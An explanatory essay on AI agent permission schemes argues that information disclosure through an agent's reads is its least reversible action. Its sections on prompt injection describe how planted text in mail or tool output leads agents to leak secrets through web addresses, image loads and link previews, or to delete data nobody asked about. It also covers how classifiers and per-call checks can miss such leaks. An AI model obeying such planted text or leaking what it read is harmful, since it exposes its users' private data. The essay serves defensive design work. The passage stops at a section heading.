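# Why information disclosure is the least reversible action an AI agent takes

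## AI agents, their permissions and how data leaks from them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human supervision of each step. People use agents to write software, answer customers, sort mail and update company records. Most of this work requires access to private material, such as an inbox, a folder of contracts or a customer database. An agent can usually read this material without asking but must ask before it changes anything, because people tend to assume that only changes are risky.

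One objection to the rule is that disclosure, meaning information reaching a party who was not entitled to it, may be the least reversible thing an agent can do. An office can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can make an outsider forget a secret. If the objection holds, the freedom to read deserves more caution than it usually gets. Judging it takes some knowledge of how agents work, how people authorise their actions, and how data gets out.

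### How an agent works

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product teams, lists three parts of an agent: a model, a set of tools, and written instructions. A tool is a function the model can call to do something such as read a file, fetch a web page or send a message. To use one, the model writes a short request that names the tool and fills in the details. Ordinary software, not the model itself, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next request. This loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, an error occurs, or the run reaches its maximum number of turns.

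The model's context is its input text, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. What enters the context normally stays for the rest of the task, so a contract that the agent opened in its second step is still there when it writes a web request in its ninth.

OpenAI's manual separates "data" tools, which retrieve information (by querying a database, reading a PDF or searching the web), from "action" tools, which act on another system (by sending an email or updating a customer record). Chip Huyen's guide to agents, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) summarised on his blog, makes much the same distinction, comparing read-only actions to sensors and write actions to actuators. A read-only tool returns information and is not meant to change the system it reads. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context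 Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a user connect tools from many suppliers.

### Permissions and approval prompts

A permission scheme is the set of rules that determines which of an agent's calls run at once, which need approval, and which the software refuses. When a call needs approval, the software pauses the loop, shows the user what the agent is about to do, and waits for a yes or a no. This pause is called the approval prompt. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, launched with a simple permission scheme. The agent could read freely but needed approval to write, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

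Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone would not prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent proposes may well be fine. But Anthropic also found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they gave each one, and it reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Designers therefore have good reason to reserve prompts for the calls that look most dangerous. An agent may also read dozens of files in one task, and a prompt for each would make it close to useless.

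### Why a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading

Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. A human who found the line would recognise it as part of the document, but the model may obey it. David C (the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where he is a technical director, publishes its staff's names in this shortened form) uses this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

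He makes the comparison with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and that process has no separate categories for data and instructions. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how web pages, emails and tool outputs join the trusted instructions in a single token sequence, and how the same layers of the network process all of it.

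Developers use special markers to label text as coming from the user or from a tool, and they train the model to give the user's words more authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which label a piece of text carried. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label in turn, so that the probes could learn only from the label's effect on that activity and not from content or style.

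The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels in place, the probes gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being "own reasoning". That fell only to 83% when the researchers removed every label. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, the reasoning passages still scored 85% for "own reasoning" and only 2% for "user". The model was relying on how the text sounded. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% of the time where they measured the most. This second result is a correlation, but it is steep and fits the explanation well.

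### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Willison coined the term in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. David C thinks the analogy has become dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable".

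Planted instructions do not always work, and models have become much better at ignoring them. Anthropic reports that, on one outside benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over a hundred attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026, and OpenAI trained its own model to find harder attacks.

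Harder tests still find failures. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security vendor, plants instructions in long office tasks of the kind that companies now give to agents:

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
| Average of the 21 models first tested | 34.9% |

PromptArmor designed its attacks to beat frontier models, so these numbers are better evidence of what a capable attacker can achieve than of how often ordinary users are affected. But one success in ten or forty attempts is a high rate for an attacker who can send unlimited emails.

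Filters that scan incoming text for attacks offer limited protection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into doing what the attacker wants. These attacks read like routine messages from a colleague, so a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to recognize it. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C reaches the same view and advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do.

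### The three conditions for data theft

Most of the attacks OpenAI sees on ChatGPT try to get the assistant to take secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. This is exfiltration, which is disclosure that an attacker causes on purpose by moving data to a place he chooses. Disclosure also happens without an attacker, such as when an agent sends a file to the wrong person.

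Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the danger to a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off.

Willison argues that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out is easy to trick into collecting its user's private data and handing it over. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't give the agent instructions, and without an outward channel the data can't leave. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, and he was still adding examples in May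 2026 (Willison, 2026). The vendors usually responded by blocking the channel through which the data left.

It is hard to find every way data can leave an agent, because many of them look like something else. Willison names three, which are making a request to a web service, loading an image, and giving the user a link to click. Each involves a web address. If the agent writes the address, it can include text from its context, which the server then receives as part of the request. From the agent's side, the call looks like fetching a page. OpenAI describes the same structure with two more general terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI's examples of a sink include following a link.

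### An office agent with three tools

A small invented case puts these pieces together. An office worker has an agent that can read her mail, delete her mail and fetch web pages. A typical permission scheme would handle the calls like this:

| Call | What happens | Does it change the mailbox? | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | The text of a message enters the agent's context | No | Runs at once |
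| Delete mail | A message leaves the inbox | Yes | Stops and asks |
| Fetch a web page | A request goes to an outside server and the page comes back | No | Runs at once if the scheme counts it as reading; asks if the scheme guards the network separately |

On Monday she asks the agent for a summary of her unread messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains planted instructions, which the agent follows. It opens an older message about a company her employer plans to buy, then requests a page from the stranger's server using an address that includes the purchase price. If the permission scheme counts fetching a page as reading, all of these calls run immediately, and she gets her summary without seeing an approval prompt.

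The agent met all of Willison's conditions with two tools. The mail-reading tool gave it both private data and untrusted content, since anyone who knows her address can put text in her inbox, and the fetch tool gave it a channel for sending data out. The agent did not use the delete tool, the only one that the scheme always guards. If it had tried to delete the message about the purchase, the scheme would have required her approval, even though most mail systems would have let her restore the message for a while.

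### The argument in five steps

Whether disclosure is the least reversible action depends on what "reversible" means. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, as when a deleted message is recovered. It is compensable if someone can make up for it at a bounded cost, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible. Reversibility-based oversight uses such grades to decide which of an agent's actions may run freely and which must wait for a person's approval. The argument against this kind of oversight follows, and later sections test each of its premises.

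1. Permission schemes let agents read freely. The usual ground is that a read leaves the system as it was. Anthropic, for example, remarks that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to live systems.

2. What an agent has read can leave by channels that look harmless. A page fetch or an image can carry it. Once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

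3. What has left cannot be recalled. *CoAgent* (2026), a system that coordinates several agents at work on the same data, equips its tools with a script that undoes their effects, but makes an exception for sending external mail, which it treats as having no reverse at any cost. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, can restore an agent's own files after a mistake, yet its undo "cannot recall what the world already saw".

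4. Oversight that rates single actions by reversibility gives reading its lowest rating. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts calls into five classes, R0 to R4, according to how well someone can recover from them. Its default gate asks for approval from R2 upward and leaves R0 and R1 to whatever rules the user's software already has. *L3M* gives read-only tools a tier of their own, and places web fetching in the tier it otherwise uses for reversible tools, on the ground that the permission names the hosts the agent may reach, while acknowledging that nobody can undo a fetch.

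5. Therefore such oversight underrates reading.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if we also assume that an action's rating should count what the action makes possible later, as well as what it does at the time. In the office example, the price reached the stranger during the fetch. A defender of the usual scale can say that the fetch deserved the strict rating and the read did not. A critic can answer that the fetch was dangerous only because of what the agent had already read, and that a scheme that rates each call separately cannot take this into account.

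## How permission schemes treat reading

The argument's first premise is that permission schemes let agents read freely because reading doesn't change the system. Claude Code is a good test case for this premise because Anthropic publishes the product's rules in detail and keeps revising them.

### What Claude Code asks about

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* sorts the agent's tools into three tiers:

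| Tier | Example | Approval needed? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading a file, searching text | No | Does not arise |
| Shell commands | Running a program | Yes | Permanently, for that command in that project |
| File changes | Editing or creating a file | Yes | Until the session ends |

Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system), including those that list a folder, print a file and search for a phrase, and it runs them without asking permission in every mode. It is stricter about web access than file access. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists both searching the web and fetching a page as needing permission, so even the basic scheme does not count everything that returns information as a harmless read.

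The agent can read freely in the folder where the user started it and in any folders the user adds, but it must ask permission to read anywhere else. Users can also write deny rules, which override every other permission. A programmer might use one to block access to the file that holds a project's passwords. Deny rules cover the agent's own file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as opening files, but not a script that opens the file directly. Anthropic advises anyone who needs to block scripts as well to turn on the sandbox, which makes the operating system enforce the boundary.

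Both limits depend on a file's location. An agent can read a project folder that contains an export of customer records as freely as one that contains only code, unless the user knows the export is there and writes a rule for it.

### Auto mode

The tiers above describe Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise accounts still begin in that mode, but sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now begin in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

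Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions, of which the classifier reviews only the third. The first tier is a fixed list of tools that "can't modify state", such as file reads, text search and code navigation. The second is edits inside the project, which skip review because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control. The third includes shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside tools. Anthropic introduces it with the sentence "Only actions with real downside potential reach the final tier", which implies premise 1, that a read has no real downside.

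The classifier doesn't receive what the agent has read, either. It gets the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but the software removes file reads, searches and everything the tools returned. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since planted text that never reaches the classifier can't manipulate it. Anthropic also argues that the classifier seldom needs the missing material. For example, posting passwords to an outside address goes against the user's wishes no matter which file prompted it.

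The argument is convincing for passwords, which are usually recognizable by their form. It is less convincing for the purchase price in the office example, which would reach the classifier as a number in a web address, with no sign of the message it came from. Anthropic accepts a related limitation. If an agent names a job on a shared computer and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

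Auto mode also loosens the limits on where the agent can read. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read outside the permitted folders, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads. If the user agrees, later reads outside those folders proceed without a prompt. In background sessions, the prompt never appears and the reads proceed. Users can turn on a setting that blocks these reads in every mode.

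Auto mode uses a separate probe to scan what the tools return and warn the agent when the text looks like an attempt to take it over. This check does not protect confidential files.

To protect confidential material, Anthropic relies mainly on rules about sending it. By default, the classifier blocks attempts to send sensitive data to outside addresses. It also stops the contents of login keys, browser profiles and similar files from entering shared code, unless the user has named both the source and the destination. A few recent rules restrict access itself, such as one against opening locations that the user has listed as sensitive. But the agent's ordinary file reads skip the classifier, so these rules can only catch access by another route, such as a request to a cloud store. By default, the classifier allows "read-only HTTP requests", meaning web requests that only fetch something.

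### The four hints in MCP

Anthropic knows what Claude Code's built-in tools do because it wrote them. An application that gets its tools through MCP depends on descriptions by other people. In MCP's vocabulary, a server offers tools and a client is the software that connects to it on the user's behalf. Since March 2025, a server's author has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, give an example of what a client might do with each:

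| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Assumed if missing | What a client can do on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | No | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite things | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry safely after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes | Check the output for untrusted content |

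By default, a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may change or destroy things and reach the outside world. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, a post that also promotes a product for policing such tools, writes that the designers chose these cautious defaults to give tool authors a reason to fill in the hints. He adds that most servers still come without hints and many clients don't apply the defaults.

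A server can also give false hints, for example by labelling a tool read-only when it deletes files. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. When the hints were first under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The specification left that decision to each client. Hungerford and colleagues report that most clients trust a server once the user has installed it, without further checks. If such a client uses the hints, the server author's claim that a tool is read-only can be enough to turn off permission prompts for that tool.

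Skipping the confirmation prompt for read-only tools may remove a safeguard against leaks. The specification advises clients to show users what a tool is about to receive, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". This matters even for read-only tools, because searching a remote service sends it the search terms. If the client shows those terms only in the confirmation prompt, users won't see them when it skips the prompt.

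None of the four hints records whether a tool returns private data. A tool that searches a company's salary records would carry the same hints as one that looks up the canteen menu. Both would be marked as read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, and closed to the outside. Dumbris points to a second gap: the open-world hint covers both taking in untrusted text and sending data out. Willison's account of data theft treats these as separate conditions, but the hint does not help a client distinguish them.

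The read-only hint also doesn't indicate how a tool's result may affect the agent. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Neither Side Confirms*, using a small notebook application. Its read-only listing tool returned the titles of the notes together with planted text asking for the deletion of a second note, which the user had not mentioned. Four of the five inexpensive models they tried deleted that note in 479 of 960 runs; the fifth never did. Stronger models would probably resist more often. The listing tool's read-only label was accurate in every run, including the 479 in which the agent then deleted the note.

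### Proposals for a hint about private data

Five proposals for new hints or closely related features were open in March 2026. One of them, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, comes from staff at GitHub and OpenAI who had found the gaps while operating MCP themselves. It would label the data a tool returns as well as the tool itself. According to Dumbris, a session's sensitivity level could rise but never fall, so an agent that had opened a confidential file would count as holding confidential material for the rest of the session. He also lists suggestions for three simpler hints, which would identify tools that return sensitive data, tools that can send data out, and tools whose effects are reversible.

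None of this has become part of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to study the proposals, but the group can only make recommendations. *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations* was still a draft then. The project's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October 2026, contains none of the five. In November the team set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version of the specification. Proposals must normally be final two and a half months before a release, so the drafts would have until about mid-January.

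The delay comes partly from a disagreement about what hints are for. Hungerford and colleagues want every proposal to name something a client would do differently because of the hint. A private-data hint easily passes that test, since a client could start asking about every outward call once the agent had opened private data. But they also hold that if a hint is useful only when it is true, software-enforced controls should do the job instead. A private-data hint does poorly on this second test, because a careless author who forgot to label the salary tool would give the client false confidence, and a dishonest one could do so on purpose. Supporters can reply that the read-only hint has the same weakness and that clients already rely on it to skip prompts.

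The Model Context Protocol team is putting an approval step at the point where data leaves. Its draft extension for transferring files, published in November 2026, has the application get the user's approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent.

### OpenAI's advice and the defaults of other products

OpenAI's manual for product teams recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, and suggests considering whether the tool reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Software can then pause before a high-risk call or pass it to a person. The list omits confidentiality, although needing an administrator's account might raise a tool's rating. The manual recommends human oversight for "sensitive" actions as well as irreversible ones, but its examples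 are cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. For personal data, it separately recommends a filter on what the model writes. A team that followed this advice exactly could give a tool that reads medical records the lowest rating and rely on the filter to catch any leak.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex CLI, follows the MCP hints closely. Yao and colleagues, who traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source products through their code, found that Codex skips the prompt for tools labelled non-destructive and either read-only or closed to the outside world. The salary search would fit all three labels. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, prompts before ordinary MCP calls but not for tools labelled read-only. Dumbris reports the same rule for Copilot, the assistant inside VS Code, and adds that ChatGPT's developer mode uses the same hint to mark each tool "READ" or "WRITE".

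A browser agent can't open a page without sending a request to whoever runs the site. Claude in Chrome lets Claude Code operate a browser. When auto mode is on, Anthropic's classifier allows the agent to visit an address that the user named or a trusted internal site, but it blocks browser actions that could carry page content, cookies or login details to another site.

These products are less typical than their popularity suggests. Of the 41 that Yao and colleagues examined, 32 had no approval step for MCP calls by default, including all 16 toolkits that developers use to build their own agents. By default, agents in those 32 products can use MCP tools to delete data as well as read it without approval. Seven products prompted before ordinary calls, and all of them except VS Code did so even when the tool was read-only. Codex used the hints to decide whether to prompt, and the remaining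 product used a classifier.

Few of the open-source products studied gave special treatment to reading over MCP. The researchers did not cover each product's built-in tools, such as Claude Code's file reader, and they judged commercial products only by their documentation.

### The case for letting agents read

An agent may open dozens of files in one task, and asking the user to approve each one would slow the work badly. The prompts would also give the user little basis for a decision. Each could show the file's name, but the risk depends on the file's contents and where the agent later sends them. A prompt before an outgoing message can at least show the user the message.

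Extra prompts would also worsen the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among Claude Code's users. The company first tried to reduce that fatigue by adding a sandbox that let the agent work largely without interruption, which cut prompts by 84%.

Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of a rule requiring every product to prompt unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive. Across the 25 applications in their sample, the share of cases in which a destructive tool could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that their software had flagged as possibly destructive and that turned out not to be, the share of cases with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The rule still exempts read-only tools, and users would see even more prompts if it covered them.

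Anthropic gives read-only database access as an example of limiting the damage an agent can do. An agent with read-only access cannot corrupt live records, however badly it goes wrong, and it would be foolish to give an agent write access that it doesn't need. But read-only access does not protect confidentiality. An agent that can read every customer's record and also send data out can expose all of them without changing any. How widely a company can safely deploy such an agent depends on what the database contains and which other tools the agent has.

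The sandbox let the agent read, and write inside the project folder, but denied it network access by default. Anthropic could remove most of the prompts about changes because it had closed the main way for information to leave. This also counts against the view that reading is safe and changing things is risky. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, takes a similar approach. Users choose which folder the agent can see and whether it may only read there, read and write, or do both without deleting. All three settings permit reading, so the choice of folder is what protects private files.

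### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 accurately describes Claude Code within the folders that the user has opened to the agent. In the ordinary modes, Claude Code reads files there without asking, and in auto mode those reads also skip the classifier. Codex and VS Code treat MCP tools labelled read-only in much the same way. The premise is too broad for agents in general, because many products have no approval step that could favour reading, and several that have one make no exception for reads over MCP. The evidence also comes mostly from programming tools. For browser agents, it is limited to a few of Anthropic's rules, which are strict about anything that could carry data to another site.

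Permission schemes let agents read without asking for two reasons. The first is the idea that a read changes nothing, which underlies Anthropic's first tier and MCP's read-only hint. The second is that people cannot attend to a prompt for every file, so the schemes would still allow unprompted reads without the first reason. Showing that reads are riskier than they look would therefore not show that agents should ask before each one, since users would soon be approving those prompts without looking.

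Permission schemes that distinguish reading from writing usually allow or block a read based on where the data is or how someone has labelled the tool, and seldom on how confidential the data is. The exceptions, such as deny rules and lists of sensitive locations, work only if somebody has identified the secrets beforehand.

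## When reading becomes disclosure

Premise 2 is that information an agent has read can leak through channels that look harmless. "Read" covers several events, from opening a file to an outsider learning its contents, and a company can keep control of a secret through most of them.

### What happens to a record after the agent opens it

In the office example, the price of a planned purchase entered the agent's context. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the software sent the price there with the next request and with each later request in the task. In that case, the price had left the company's computers even though the agent had not yet used a tool to send anything.

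Some copies remain after the task ends. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the security risks of agents, warns that application logs may store entire interactions, including what the tools retrieved, and that companies may keep conversations to retrain models. An agent with memory may also save a note about the purchase for later sessions.

| Step | Who then holds the price | What the company can still do |
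|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the message and holds it in context | The agent's software | End the task or close the outward channels |
| The software passes the context to the model's provider | The provider | Rely on its contract with the provider |
| The software stores the text in logs or memory | Whoever runs those stores | Have the copies deleted, if it knows about them |
| The agent shows the text to a user | The user | Rely on the user's duty of confidence |
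| The text reaches an outsider | The outsider | Ask the outsider to delete it |

The first step is access. Disclosure begins only when the information reaches a party not entitled to it, so the steps in between may or may not be disclosure. A provider the company has approved is entitled to process the message. But an employee who connects customer records to an unapproved service has disclosed them at the second step, before the agent does anything unusual.

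The company's control weakens once a copy is in the provider's logs, because only the provider can delete it and the company has to trust that it did. The company loses control entirely when a copy reaches someone it can't stop from using the copy or require to delete it, which normally happens at the last step. So people who want agents to read freely are right that a read is not in itself a disclosure. Premise 2 is about how easily an agent can get from the first step to the last without making a call that looks like sending.

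### Reads that send

In the office example, the price went out in the address of a web request, which the server receives before it returns any page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so an attacker can read such data in the log. The user may notice nothing, since the software can make the request in the background while it loads an image or previews a link.

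An agent can leak data through a link even if it has no tool for fetching pages. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack show link previews, and the app has to request a link's address to build one. PromptArmor points out that if an agent's reply contains a link with private data in it, the app can send that data to an outsider as soon as the reply appears, before anyone clicks.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, recounts a 2023 report to OpenAI and Microsoft of a version that needed no click. Microsoft stopped its Bing chatbot from loading most images that May, while OpenAI initially showed little interest in a fix. Some still consider fetching harmless. PolicyLayer, a vendor that catalogues agent tools, rates one web-fetching tool "Low Risk" because it retrieves content without creating, changing or deleting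 anything.

### What "safe" means on the web

That rating resembles a much older idea in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to make requests to web servers. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines those requests, calls a type of request "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the program making it neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET, the usual request for fetching a page, is safe, but POST, which programs use to submit forms and publish messages, is not. This distinction lets search engines crawl the web and browsers load pages in advance with little risk of accidentally deleting or buying something.

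This definition doesn't cover secrecy. Fielding notes that most servers log each request, and that the request still counts as safe because the visitor didn't ask for the log entry. But the log entry is how confidential information in the request leaks.

Fielding separately warns that web addresses are "intended to be shared, not secured" and that it is unwise to put anything sensitive in one. Developers who need to submit sensitive data often prefer POST, which can carry the data in the body of the request, where servers are less likely to log it. The standard classes POST as unsafe even though it is the more discreet choice, and Fielding lists this among the drawbacks of using POST for a simple lookup.

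A new type of request, QUERY, removes that drawback. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines it for searches too long to fit in an address. QUERY carries the search in its body, as POST does, but is registered as safe because it asks for no change. Keeping the search out of the address protects users from people who read logs along the way, but not when the server's owner is the person who shouldn't have the data. A permission scheme that allowed every "safe" request would also allow a QUERY, whatever text it carried.

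The web's designers had little reason to treat reading a page as disclosing information, because a person who types an address usually knows what is in it. An agent, however, can compose an address from files that its user isn't looking at. Claude Code allows "read-only HTTP requests" by default, but "read-only" means only that the request doesn't change the server, so a separate rule has to deal with secrets in the address.

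OpenAI and Anthropic both now treat fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data. OpenAI lets an agent load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. If the crawler hasn't found the address, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. A list of trusted sites would be simpler, but many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to its Deep Research agent's searches, since a search also sends text to somebody else.

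Anthropic doesn't allow Claude to make up addresses for its fetch tool. Each address must come from the user or from an earlier search or fetch, according to Anthropic's developer page *Web fetch tool*. The company still advises against turning the tool on where Claude handles both untrusted text and sensitive data, and says that some risk remains. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a hole in this design. Claude's memory of the user's past conversations could leak through a tool for reading web pages, so Premise 2 holds for tools of this kind.

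### The case for leaving local reads alone

Someone who thinks agents should be free to read can accept all of this and reply that fetching a web page was never only reading. On this view, an agent could open mail, files and calendars freely as long as something checked its web requests as well as the emails it sends. Shavit (2026) makes and tests this argument in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*.

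In Shavit's system, a language model uses the user's request and the list of available tools to write a plan before the agent starts work. The plan lists the tools the task should need, the details the request already settles (such as a named recipient), and sometimes the order of the steps. Planted text can't influence the plan, because the model writes it before the agent has read anything. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's tool calls against the plan.

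In one example, a user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to an event. The event's description contains planted instructions to email a stranger. The plan lists only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email.

The check also flagged at least one call in 40% of the tasks that contained no attack, often because the agent had looked up something the plan didn't mention. Shavit therefore exempted tools that only read the user's own data, reasoning that a read prompted by planted text is harmless until the agent writes or sends something.

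The tools came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places agents in simulated office, chat, travel and banking settings and plants instructions in what they read. Shavit sorted its 69 tools by hand, from their descriptions, before running the experiment:

- 44 were local reads, which look up the user's own mail, files, bookings or accounts and have no outward effect;
- one was an external read, a tool that fetches web pages;
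- 24 were writes or outward actions.

Shavit then replayed logs of an older agent, built on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and worked out which calls the check would have stopped. Without a defence, attacks had succeeded in 45.7% of runs on the 76 test tasks. In the table, "harmful step" means the first malicious call that is not a local read.

| Calls exempt from the check | Attacks that got past it at the harmful step | Attack-free tasks with a blocked call |
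|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Local reads | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Local reads and web fetches | 5.8% | 17.5% |

Exempting the local reads spared users some interruptions with no measured loss of security. Users benefited more in a version of the check without the rules about order, where the exemption cut the share of blocked tasks from 16.2% to 8.8% and 4.3% of attacks got through either way. Exempting the web-fetching tool as well nearly tripled the success rate of attacks on the full check. Shavit concludes that the tool must stay under audit because a fetch can carry data out. This is strong support for premise 2 because Shavit is defending free reads.

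The unchanged 2.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure ignores malicious local reads by definition, so exempting them could hardly have changed it. Shavit introduced this measure after noticing that the exemption changed which malicious call came first, but also reports the original measure, which counts the first malicious call of any kind. On the original measure, attack success rose from 3.3% to 11.4%, because some attacks began with a local read such as a mail search. Shavit replies that the check still caught the later, harmful step. That reply is fair only if the mail search itself did no harm, which the new measure assumes.

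The attacks themselves provide better support. Nearly all the successful ones included a write or an outward call, and there were only two cases in the test tasks where Shavit failed to identify one. But AgentDojo sets the attackers' goals, so this result partly reflects the benchmark's design. Shavit concedes that the check would miss an attack that leaked data through reads alone or used a tool wrongly classed as a local read. In a small live trial with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, so the percentages describe protection for an older agent that was more susceptible to such instructions.

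### Passwords, memories and shared answers

Suppose an agent searching a project folder opens a file containing the password to a paid service. Shavit's view handles this case well. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, distinguishes finding credentials from misusing them, and the damage it lists (unexpected bills, exhausted quotas and disrupted service) comes from the misuse. A password that stays in the context does none of this damage, and using it takes another call, which software can check. But the check needs to consider whose authority the agent is using. If the agent uses a found password to look up colleagues' salaries, it is only reading, but nobody gave it access to those records.

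Memory is harder to deal with because an agent can read data in one task and send it in another. An agent might read a contract on Monday and save a note about it, then load that note on Thursday for an unrelated task and encounter planted instructions on a web page. The data still has to leave through an outward call, so the view holds in principle. But a check of Thursday's calls alone would not turn up a private file. Paul demonstrated this type of leak with secrets the user had shared in earlier conversations.

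An agent's memory can also leak information without any outward call. Google warns of agents whose memory is not properly separated between users. If one user's agent looks up a note and finds another user's medical details, the lookup is the disclosure. The tool's description would probably class the lookup as a local read, so the exemption for local reads would let it run.

The view fits less well when several people share an agent. For example, a manager might add an agent to a team's chat channel and let it read everything the manager can. If a colleague asks what is happening next month, the agent might mention the planned redundancies, even though all it has done is read some files and reply. Shavit's system checks tool calls, but answering a question need not involve one.

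Shavit could count the answer as a form of sending. The principle would then hold, but almost every task would end with a send, and the check would require knowing who is entitled to each fact. In a related example from Google, someone tricks an agent into revealing a user's health history when it should be booking a restaurant table. The restaurant is entitled to some of the user's details, but not their health history. Google recommends that agents share only what suits the context, which is much harder to implement in software than a list of approved tools.

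### Harmless facts that add up

A secret can leak even when no single message contains it. In a web standard, Fielding warns that removing personal details from each entry in a server's log is generally not enough to hide who made the requests, because people can match the entries with other records. The standard also describes how ordinary browser details, such as version and preferred languages, can together identify one device.

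An agent can give away a secret like this without an attacker. If the office worker asks for help with the planned purchase, the agent might search for the target company's owners, then its debts, then the rules on mergers. The agent doesn't mention a purchase in any of these searches, but the people running a search service that receives all of them could guess that one is planned. Shavit is right that the harm comes from what the agent sends out. Checking each outgoing call separately doesn't prevent that harm, because each search is acceptable on its own and would probably be in the plan.

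### The email that the user asked for

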